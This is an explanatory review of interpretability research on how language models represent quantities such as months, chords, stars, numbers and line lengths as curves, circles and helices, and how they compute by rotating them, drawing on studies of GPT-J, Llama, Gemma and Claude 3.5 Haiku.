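Shifting every month by the same amount is one kind of symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to others. A symmetry here is any rearrangement of a family of words that leaves their co-occurrence table unchanged. A family's symmetries form a group, and each group has basic functions (the entries of its irreducible representations) that serve the same role as sines and cosines. The embedding coordinates are built from these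 functions, and the text determines only how large each one is.

Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Moving all the chords up by the same interval should leave the statistics roughly unchanged, and so should an inversion that swaps major chords with minor ones. Storan and colleagues averaged all the entries that these two symmetries treat as equal. The resulting table, with only 19 free numbers, still accounted for 82% of the variation in the original, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, and the largest pair follows the circle of fifths familiar from music theory. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual chord positions was 0.98. (Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so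 1 means the same direction.)

The third example is the night sky. If how often two stars co-occur depends only on the angle between them, the coordinates should be spherical harmonics, which are waves on the surface of a sphere. The three lowest harmonics are a star's position in three dimensions, so plotting them gives an ordinary sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found such a sphere in the activations of large language models for 188 stars and constellations. Storan and colleagues reanalysed these activations and found that five of the seven models also had the higher harmonics, in the predicted order. In Mistral Large 2, the three lowest harmonics matched the activations with a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the researchers shuffled the objects. For the next five harmonics, the similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.17 after shuffling.

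The higher harmonics are a success for the theory, which predicted them before anyone had looked for them. The evidence linking the sphere to text is weaker. Storan and colleagues started with 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence correlated with position in the sky. Embeddings from those four matched the sphere at 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects, but choosing books by that correlation made some match likely. A Wikipedia sample 130 times as large showed no correlation. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much stargazing text would produce a sphere as clear as the model's. A large language model may well have been trained on that much, but this is a guess.

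Many families of words have no such symmetry, as Storan and colleagues acknowledge. They chose months, chords and stars because these do.

### Measuring distance along the curve

If a curve comes from similarities, it should be possible to recover the similarities from the curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, work out when this is possible. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as dates and the number of days between them. They assume that each value has its own point on the manifold and that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth decreasing function g of d².

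For two vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity). For values that are very close together, this is approximately −2g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. A small step in the feature therefore moves the representation by √(−2g′(0)) times as much, and adding up the steps gives

length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length along the feature

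So the shortest path along the manifold, unlike a straight line across the inside of the curve, measures how far apart two values are, up to a choice of units.

Modell and colleagues estimated these routes by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart. A curve can therefore put values in the right order without preserving the distances between them. When the researchers measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between distances rose to 0.99. They chose this scale after seeing that an even one failed, so it needs a test on another model.

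The assumption about g conflicts with the exponential law for months. Near zero, e^(−d/σ) is about 1 − d/σ, which is not a smooth function of d². A continuous curve containing every harmonic of that law would wiggle at all scales and have infinite length. Dropping the higher harmonics makes it smooth. This may partly explain why the text embeddings matched a simple distance only after Modell and colleagues projected them onto a few principal components. Their own explanation is that the remaining components carry other aspects of meaning.

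### Many values in few dimensions

Co-occurrence between words can't fully explain these shapes, because networks also form curves for quantities that no word names. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, counts the characters in the current line to predict line breaks, and its representations of the counts lie on a rippled curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* explains the ripples as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping different counts distinguishable.

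Suppose a model must distinguish counts from 1 to 150. It could place them along a single direction, but then the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1, or neighbouring counts would be too close to separate from noise. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard size, which removes much of the information that length could carry. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate the counts perfectly but require 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length.

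A toy calculation shows where the ripples come from. In 150 dimensions, 150 vectors can easily be arranged in a ring, with each similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. Projecting their 150 × 150 similarity matrix onto its top five eigenvectors gives the best approximation available in five dimensions. In this approximation, similarity drops below zero just beyond the neighbours, rises above zero further away, and keeps alternating round the ring, a pattern engineers call ringing.

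The ideal matrix is circulant, so this is the months' calculation again. Its top five eigenvectors are a constant and two sine–cosine pairs, and the similarity between two vectors at an angle θ round the ring becomes

c₀ + c₁ cos θ + c₂ cos 2θ

No choice of three constants makes this sum fall to zero and stay flat. Cutting a Fourier series short leaves ripples, known as ringing. The researchers got the same pattern without eigenvectors by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional hypersphere. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

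In Haiku itself, six principal components captured 95% of the variance in the average activations for the 150 counts, and the similarities between those averages showed the same ringing as in the toy model. A linear probe for the count reached an R² of 0.985, which on its own would have suggested that the averages lay along a straight line.

Modell and colleagues point out another advantage of extra bends. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input. A simple arc is enough if later layers use only a value z, but if they also use z² or z³, the curve has to bend through more dimensions so that weighted sums can recover those too. Both arguments show that a rippled curve would be useful, but not that training produced it for that reason. For the months of the year, co-occurrence statistics alone are enough to explain the shape.

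### Curves that appear in almost any data

Statisticians knew about these shapes long before language models. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed 669 votes in the 2005 US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, d, and converted it to 1 − e^(−d), which shrinks the differences between large disagreements. They then mapped the members using multidimensional scaling, a relative of principal component analysis. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

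Their model of a single party contains no horseshoe. It places the members at equal intervals along a straight line from left to right. Even so, if x is a member's position from 0 to 1, the first two coordinates on the map are approximately proportional to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), less a constant

The first wave rises from one end of the party to the other and the second rises and then falls, so plotting one against the other always gives an arch. Each eigenvalue is 1/(1 + a²), where a is the frequency of the wave. Karkada and colleagues derived the same formulas, apart from a change of scale, for historical years, so the same theory explains both the curve of years in a language model and a well-known statistical artefact.

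Principal component analysis rotates the data and drops some coordinates, so it cannot bend a straight line. If the plot shows an arch, the points also lie on a curve in the full space. Voting records form such a curve because moving along the political spectrum flips one vote after another, and each vote is a separate dimension. An arch requires only an ordering and a similarity that fades with distance, so it is not evidence of anything further, such as a second political variable or a purpose behind the shape.

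*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations" in neuroscience. If recordings are smooth in time, or are copies of one signal with different delays, their principal components oscillate even when nothing in the brain does. Very different datasets can also have the same principal components, so the components alone do not identify what produced them. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar link between principal components and Fourier waves for physical systems that look the same from every point of a grid. Even a random walk in many dimensions traces Lissajous curves when plotted on its principal components.

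Several checks can distinguish a real cycle from an arch. In a cycle, the leading eigenvalues come in equal pairs, and the last point on the curve lies next to the first. Storan and colleagues found two approximate pairs among the first four eigenvalues for the months. In the voting model, the first two eigenvalues are unequal (0.07 and 0.02), and the ends of the horseshoe don't meet. Modell and colleagues found that the years of the twentieth century form an open curve that winds through three dimensions, although Engels and colleagues had listed them as a circle alongside months and weekdays. Modell and colleagues also found that weekdays and months in Mistral bend considerably along the third component, which the familiar flat plots don't show.

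Shuffling the labels is the most common control, but it is weaker than it looks. In the months experiment by Storan and colleagues, the prediction matched the embeddings at 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. This rules out the possibility that the fitting procedure is flexible enough to find a circle in any data. But shuffling also destroys the smoothness of the data. Smoothness alone can produce an arch, so an arch would pass the same test. A stricter comparison would use artificial data with the same smoothness and number of points, but no cycle. Another stricter test is to predict the sizes of the harmonics from text before looking at the activations, because the prediction is less likely to succeed by accident.

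Only an intervention can show that the network uses the curve. Researchers erased the six-dimensional subspace that held the character count in Haiku and, for comparison, random subspaces of the same size. Erasing the character-count subspace did substantial damage only where the next token was a line break. Replacing its six coordinates with their average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. A plotting artefact could not have this effect, but the six dimensions might matter to the model regardless of the shape the points form in them.

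## How can a network compute by rotating a representation?

To show that a network uses the shape of a representation, researchers need to find a later step in the network's computation that works only because the representation is curved. The best examples so far are calculations in which a network rotates a circle or slides a curve along itself.

### Adding on a clock face

The idea comes from very small transformers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to find the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. Hours on a clock face add the same way, modulo 12.

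We can add 8 and 6 modulo 12 by treating each number as an angle on a clock face, at 30° per hour. Eight is 240° and six is 180°. The sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2.

The network doesn't store the angle itself. It stores a point on the circle, whose coordinates are the cosine and sine of the angle, so 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is (−1, 0). Adding these coordinates gives (−1.5, −0.87), which is not the point for 2. To add the angles x and y, the network needs the formulas

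cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

which give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°.

Both formulas are non-linear because they multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A weighted sum of the four coordinates can only produce a term that depends on x plus a term that depends on y, and cos(x + y) cannot be written that way. If y were fixed, cos y and sin y would be constants, so a fixed matrix of weights could rotate every point on the circle by y. Multiplication is needed when the angle depends on another input.

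To read out the answer, the network gives each candidate answer, at angle z, a score of cos(x + y − z). This score is the inner product of the candidate's point and the point for the sum, so computing it takes only another weighted sum. In the clock example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, only 0.002 less than the correct one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles. Adding one moves the point by 14/113 of a turn on the first circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. The network adds the scores from the five circles, so if all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the number after it about −2.

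Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the trained weights. The map from the network's 512 neurons to its outputs used almost only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Keeping only the part of the neurons' activity along these directions halved the network's error, while removing that part and keeping the rest made the network do worse than random guessing.

The training examples were a random 30% of all pairs, so no two numbers appeared together unusually often. The word statistics that explain the circle of months therefore can't explain these circles, which must come from the addition task itself. The networks first memorised the training pairs and then, after about 10,000 passes through them, quickly became accurate on new pairs, a delay that researchers call grokking. The circles formed gradually and were mostly in place before this improvement, which came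 as training removed the memorised answers.

### Clocks and pizzas

A network can also add on a circle without multiplying coordinates directly. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it could only average the two numbers' points. The average of the points for 8 and 6 lies at 210°, half of 420°. The average for 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, lies at 30°, directly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its average on the line through these two points, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of a pizza. The non-linear step then only has to treat opposite points alike, as an absolute value does, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values.

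The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The points for 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do the points for 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. On addition modulo 59, the constant-attention network scored 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle and 91.4% when they left it three. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

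Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design lead networks to different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They reanalysed two of the networks Zhong and colleagues had trained, a "clock" and a "pizza", and found that the inputs to the neurons formed the same filled disc in both, with two principal components explaining over 99% of the variance. In their view, both networks add the two points and leave the non-linear step to the neurons, and the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one method in both. Each group of neurons responds alike to numbers spaced at a regular interval (about every fourth number for one group), and only the correct answer fits all the groups. The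 two sides disagree about where the multiplication happens, but both accept that the numbers start on circles and that the network reads the answer from waves in a + b.

Multiplication modulo 113 seemed to work differently from addition, because the number embeddings contained waves of every frequency rather than a handful. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the embeddings looked complicated only because researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of a single base, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the embeddings contain only a few frequencies, and multiplication becomes addition on a circle.

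### A helix for ordinary numbers

A transformer that only does modular addition may have little in common with a language model. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a similar method in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B by having them add two numbers, each from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

They modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix multiplied by a list of nine values: a itself, together with

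cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period T, this would be an ordinary helix, which circles an axis while moving steadily along it. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in GPT-J's activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark were more cautious about 100, but included it because it was strong and suits a decimal number system.

The periods can work somewhat like digits. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at 252° and 25 is at 180°. These angles add to 432°, which is equivalent to 72°, the position of 2, the last digit of 62. On the circle with period 100, the angles add to 223.2°, the position of 62 itself, but neighbouring numbers there are only 3.6° apart. A model could use this circle for the approximate size of the answer and the shorter periods for the exact value.

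To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum, say 12 + 25, replaced the activation for 12 with the fitted helix point for 37, and measured how much the score for 62 (37 + 25) rose. The table compares this with inserting the first nine principal components of the activation for the new number, the circles without the straight axis, or a polynomial in a. Each figure is the largest rise at any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise from inserting the whole activation.

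| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

Inserting a point computed from the helix gives better evidence about shape than adding noise to a subspace, because the point contains only what the helix formula predicts. For addition, this worked better than using the top nine principal components, which capture as much variance as any nine directions can. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. The circles alone worked nearly as well as the full helix, so its straight axis contributes little. In three of the other tasks, the principal components worked better than the helix, so the activations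 probably contain something that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token of the prompt. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into the answer. At some layers, a nine-value helix for a + b reproduced more of the last token's effect on the answer than 27 principal components did.

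They suspect that GPT-J uses the sine and cosine formulas, but they could not isolate the multiplication step, and they acknowledge that the pizza method or a mixture of methods is possible. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. So there is good evidence that the models represent the inputs and the answer as circles, but much less evidence about how they compute the answer from the inputs.

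Waves alone are poor evidence that a model calculates with them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, recurrent networks and even classical word embeddings, which do no arithmetic. A linear classifier can recover a number's remainder after division by the period from only some of these models. The waves are necessary for this but not sufficient. Models can learn a representation that makes the remainder recoverable from ordinary text or from training on addition with numbers that span several tokens, so its presence doesn't show what the model learned it for. However, *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama reuses the same three periods for calendar questions.

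### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Breaking lines in fixed-width text requires subtraction, which a language model has to do without seeing the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces most of this calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters, so Haiku predicts a line break. In a matching prompt where the answer is "tin", Haiku predicts "tin". To get both right, it has to estimate the line width, the current count, the remaining space and the length of a word it has not yet produced.

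The current count lies on the rippled curve described earlier, in a six-dimensional subspace. A linear probe can read the count accurately, but Haiku does not store it along the probe's direction, and you can't infer the rotation that comes next from that direction.

Gurnee and colleagues also described the count with features from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. Ten of its features cover the curve in overlapping ranges. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and the next from about 45 to 65. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths locate the count more precisely. The ranges widen at higher counts, much as people and animals judge large numbers less precisely than small ones. An activation rebuilt from the ten features stays close to the original curve, with slight kinks at the features' own directions.

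This representation is both curved and dense. Gurnee and colleagues call the subspace "densely active" and give this as a reason to expect little superposition in it. Each of the ten features is active on only part of a line, but the count they represent together is present almost all the time, so a list of sparse features can hide a dense variable.

### Rotating one curve onto another

To detect the end of a line, Haiku has to compare the current count with the line width. The line-break tokens represent the width on a separate curve, and attention heads make the comparison. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a "query" and each earlier token's activation by another to get a "key". The inner product of the query and an earlier token's key determines how strongly the head attends to that token.

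In the residual stream, the two curves are only weakly aligned. For example, a linear probe's direction for a count of 80 is most similar to the direction for a width of 80, but the highest cosine similarity for any such pair is only about 0.25. After one head's query and key matrices have transformed them, the highest similarity is close to 1, and each count's direction is most similar to the direction for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. This works for any line width because the head responds to the difference between the count and the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

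On a simple circle, the head's score would be cos(x + y − z), where x is the angle for the count, z is the angle for the width, and y is a fixed offset. The same formula reads out the answer in modular addition. Since y is fixed, the head's weights can do the rotation, and the inner product of the query and the key does the multiplication. A straight-line representation would not work here, because if the count and the width were lengths along one direction, their product would keep growing as the line of text filled up, instead of peaking near the end.

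A linear map can slide a curve along itself if the curve is built from sine–cosine pairs, but most curves don't allow this. A matrix can rotate the first pair by some angle, the second by twice that angle, and so on, which moves every point along by the same number of characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku's curve comes close to this form. Sine and cosine waves explained at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

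One head is not enough to represent how many characters remain, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku has several such heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. One changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another between 10 and 20, and a third between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but the sum of their outputs forms a curve in two dimensions, with the character counts evenly spaced along it. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted from the geometry that there would be others. Erasing this two-dimensional subspace seriously harmed Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a line break, and substituting the representation of a different number of remaining characters changed its prediction.

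The final comparison is simpler and needs only a weighted sum and a threshold, with no rotation or multiplication. About 90% of the way through the model, the remaining space and the length of the next token are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, along curves that are only slightly bent. If we plot the remaining space on a horizontal axis and the token length on a vertical one, a straight diagonal line separates the tokens that fit from those that don't.

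Gurnee and colleagues derived this boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. It scored a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time (an AUROC of 0.91). Some errors come from Haiku's own guesses about the next word, and some from the simplicity of a three-dimensional classifier. The account also works better for single tokens than for words that span several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues expect the real mechanism to be more complicated.

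### How several heads build a curve

No single token contains the count, so the network has to compute it. In the first layer, several attention heads attend to the last line break by default. One of them does so for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. While it attends to the line break, its output can only indicate that the line is short. Its output then corresponds to about 16 characters, or four tokens of average length, adjusted if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. The other heads do the same at different distances.

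Each head's output moves back and forth along roughly one direction. The outputs change at different points in the line, so as the count rises, their sum moves first along one direction and then along another, tracing a curve. Five heads in the first layer are enough to predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding heads from the second layer, for eleven in all, raises the R² to 0.97. The second-layer heads refine the rough count from the first layer.

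### Visual illusions and open models

If this account is right, it should be possible to make Haiku miscount. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a block in listings of code changes. Counting from that point might make sense there, but not in prose. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and Haiku no longer predicted a new line. The string also misled Haiku when they asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

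They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break from 0.79, but a line break remained the most likely prediction. The few that lowered it much more were mainly other pieces of code or punctuation that separates items. Strings that distracted the counting heads more tended to lower the probability more. This is useful evidence because nobody would have thought to look for this error without seeing how the heads behave elsewhere. But it is still a correlation across strings, and a string could also disrupt the prediction in other ways.

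Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights are private. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on open models with text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma 2 9B predicted 77.9% of the line breaks, and a linear probe for its count reached an R² of 0.87. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% and the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 63.8%, so size alone does not explain the ability. In the stronger models the average activations followed smooth curves, and T-Tech found SAE features in Llama and Gemma that each peaked at a particular count.

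Unlike in Haiku, the probes worked best no earlier than layer 3, and three principal components accounted for at least 94% of the variance in the stronger models. T-Tech did not intervene on the models or look for heads that rotate the curves. The representation seems to be common, but the evidence for the full mechanism comes from one model.

### Features and geometry as two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same mechanism. Apart from some reconstruction error, the strengths of the ten features determine a point on the curve, and vice versa. The calculation done by a boundary-detecting head can likewise be described as a table of weights linking each count feature to each width feature, or as a rotation. With ten features on each side, the table would have a hundred entries, but it would not show that they all follow from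 one offset.

They call this extra burden a "complexity tax". The feature description may be true, but it breaks a simple operation into many small pieces. The geometric description also led them to expect additional heads, which a list of interacting features would not obviously have suggested.

But Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they began by probing and patching without features. They did not know that the line width and the current count were separate variables, or that Haiku stored the width only on line-break tokens, and their first probes looked for a single direction. They found these variables through the features, but not immediately. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text wrapped at known widths.

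The equivalence may also be unusually neat in this case. Crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve into very similar stretches, perhaps because the start of the line gives them all a fixed point. Even so, one stretch, from about 20 to 45 characters, had three features that responded most strongly at different line widths. The researchers could draw the curve only because they could calculate the count for every token. They had no comparable variable for the steps that involve meaning, such as working out that the next word is "aluminum", and relied on features alone for those.

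## Does the shape of a representation control what the model does?

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, shows that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model places the months on a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps around it, even though small transformers add numbers by rotating points on a circle. A second study of the same model, by an overlapping team, found that a circle in a later layer does control the answer. The two findings are compatible because they concern different steps of the calculation.

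### Finding where Llama adds

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama about months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums. For each task they looked for a small subspace of the residual stream that held one variable, such as the starting month. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a matrix R whose columns are perpendicular directions. It then replaces the part of an activation h that lies along those directions with the same part of h′, an activation from another prompt:

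h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

Training adjusts R until the swap changes the answer in the intended way. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, which is two months after October.

At the last token of the prompt, eight dimensions were enough for each variable in the weekday task. Just before the block of neurons in layer 18, swapping the starting day gave the intended answer on 98.7% of test pairs, and swapping the number of days gave it on 98.5%. Just after that block, neither swap worked cleanly any more, but swapping the answer itself worked on 98.3%, so Llama combines the two inputs in layer 18. The months showed the same pattern with somewhat lower scores.

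If the model did this by rotating the circle of months, the circle should be there. Feucht and colleagues found a circle for the starting month at that month's token, across the layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

### Patching 14 into a question about months

To find out what layer 18 produces instead, they copied the relevant subspace of the activation from "6+8=" into questions about months. Llama then tended to answer "February", whatever the question was. Across all the sums, the patch worked about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly without intervention.

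The reverse patch, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, is more informative. It made Llama answer 14. Over 60% of these patches produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none produced a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, so they would be the same point on a circle of months, but the patches made Llama give different numbers for them. Representing the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 would also explain the extra 100, because these periods all divide 100 and so 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle.

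Llama's mistakes also fit this account. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, as in "three months after June". Accuracy fell to 55% when the sum was larger and the answer fell in a new year. Some of these questions involved offsets of up to 24 months, which may be harder for other reasons, but accuracy was only 68% even for sums from 13 to 24. If Llama were rotating round a circle of months, passing December would be like passing any other month. When Llama got a question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching showed in 63% of interventions that it had computed the right sum. Many of the errors therefore come from converting the sum to a month, a step that rotation would have made unnecessary.

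### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Llama uses circles to add in questions about months, weekdays and hours, but the circles have periods of 2, 5 and 10, which match the decimal number system. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to read the sine and cosine of the answer for each period. When they applied the same probes to the calendar and clock questions, the activations at layer 18 formed circles with those periods.

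They then used the probes to steer the model. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, moving each pair of coordinates to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, this worked in every task. The probes had never been trained on a month or a weekday, so this is good evidence that the tasks share a representation.

However, the researchers had to place the new points ten times as far from the centre as the original ones. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can control the answer at that strength, but not that they determine it at their normal size. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the features may not fully override later computation. Another possibility is that copies of the original sum remain elsewhere in the activation. The averages also hide a lot of variation between prompts. Steering mostly failed on "three months after January"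 but worked for most targets on "seven months after January".

The neurons provide stronger evidence because the experiments on them need smaller changes. A neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth version of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other sum. Adding angles requires this kind of multiplication, which the earlier work on GPT-J could not isolate. In one neuron, for example, one factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five.

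Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, whose outputs lie largely in the subspace for the answer to ordinary sums. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The outputs in each group add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum for that period. The table shows accuracy when the researchers set either these neurons or all the others in the layer to zero.

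| Task | No change | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, adding 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, adding 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, adding 1–24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to these tasks, but accuracy without them stays well above guessing, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only these two shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as expected if the model had lost its circle with period 2.

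The weekday results are harder to interpret. The patching experiments make sense only if Monday counts as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. They also studied just one model and tested only forward addition, so we don't know whether Llama answers "What month is four months before July?" the same way.

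### Steering along the circle at layer 28

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of Llama's activations matches the shape of its outputs. They used similar questions about weekdays and months, and others about letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They looked at the last token's activations in layer 28 of 32, after the model has worked out the answer.

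They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged those that shared a correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities. When the answer is Friday, Llama gives most of the probability to Friday and some to nearby days such as Thursday and Saturday, so the average outputs for the seven days also form a loop. To measure the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q, they used the Hellinger distance:

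d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both curves pass through the same values in the same order. If the steps between neighbouring values are roughly equal on each curve, the distance along either curve is roughly proportional to the number of steps, so the two distances must be correlated. The researchers had to intervene to show that one curve controls the other.

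They moved the activation from one day to another through 50 intermediate points, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the effect over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day. Across the four tasks, the outputs on straight paths were 2.8 times as far from the natural output curve as those on curved paths.

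### Why a straight line skips the days in between

Every point on a straight path from Monday to Thursday is a mixture of the activations for those two days. In a simple model, the seven days are equally spaced round a circle, and each day's score is the inner product of the current activation and that day's point. Halfway along the path, Tuesday and Wednesday each score 0.20, while Monday and Thursday each score 0.05. The days in between score only slightly higher because the halfway point is close to the centre of the circle.

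The real curve can also contain a second sine–cosine pair that completes two cycles in a week, like the curve for months described earlier, so it is not a flat circle. On this second pair, the halfway point scores −0.56 for Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.81 for Monday and Thursday. If the second pair has more than about 11% of the weight of the first, Monday and Thursday score higher overall, and probability moves from one to the other without concentrating on the days between. That threshold is low. In Karkada and colleagues' theory of the curve for months, the second pair always has at least half the amplitude of the first, which gives it at least a quarter of the weight in an inner product. Moving along the curve avoids the problem because it rotates both pairs together.

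There is good reason to expect straight paths to fail partway, but the comparison in the experiment was not quite fair. According to the appendix by Wurgaft and colleagues, steering along the curve changed the prompt's activation only within the 64 principal components, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. Some of the disruption may therefore come from losing information unrelated to the day. A straight path within the same 64 components would have been a better control. The advantage of curved steering also applies mainly to the intermediate points. Both methods aim for the same average activation at the end, so the route matters less to someone who only wants to change the answer from Monday to Thursday.

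Wurgaft and colleagues got more convincing evidence by running the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and used optimisation to find activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line and did not use the fitted activation curve. For weekdays, the path it found matched that curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For months, the figures were 0.75 and 0.32. The match was poorer for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24, so apparently different activations can produce much the same outputs in that case.

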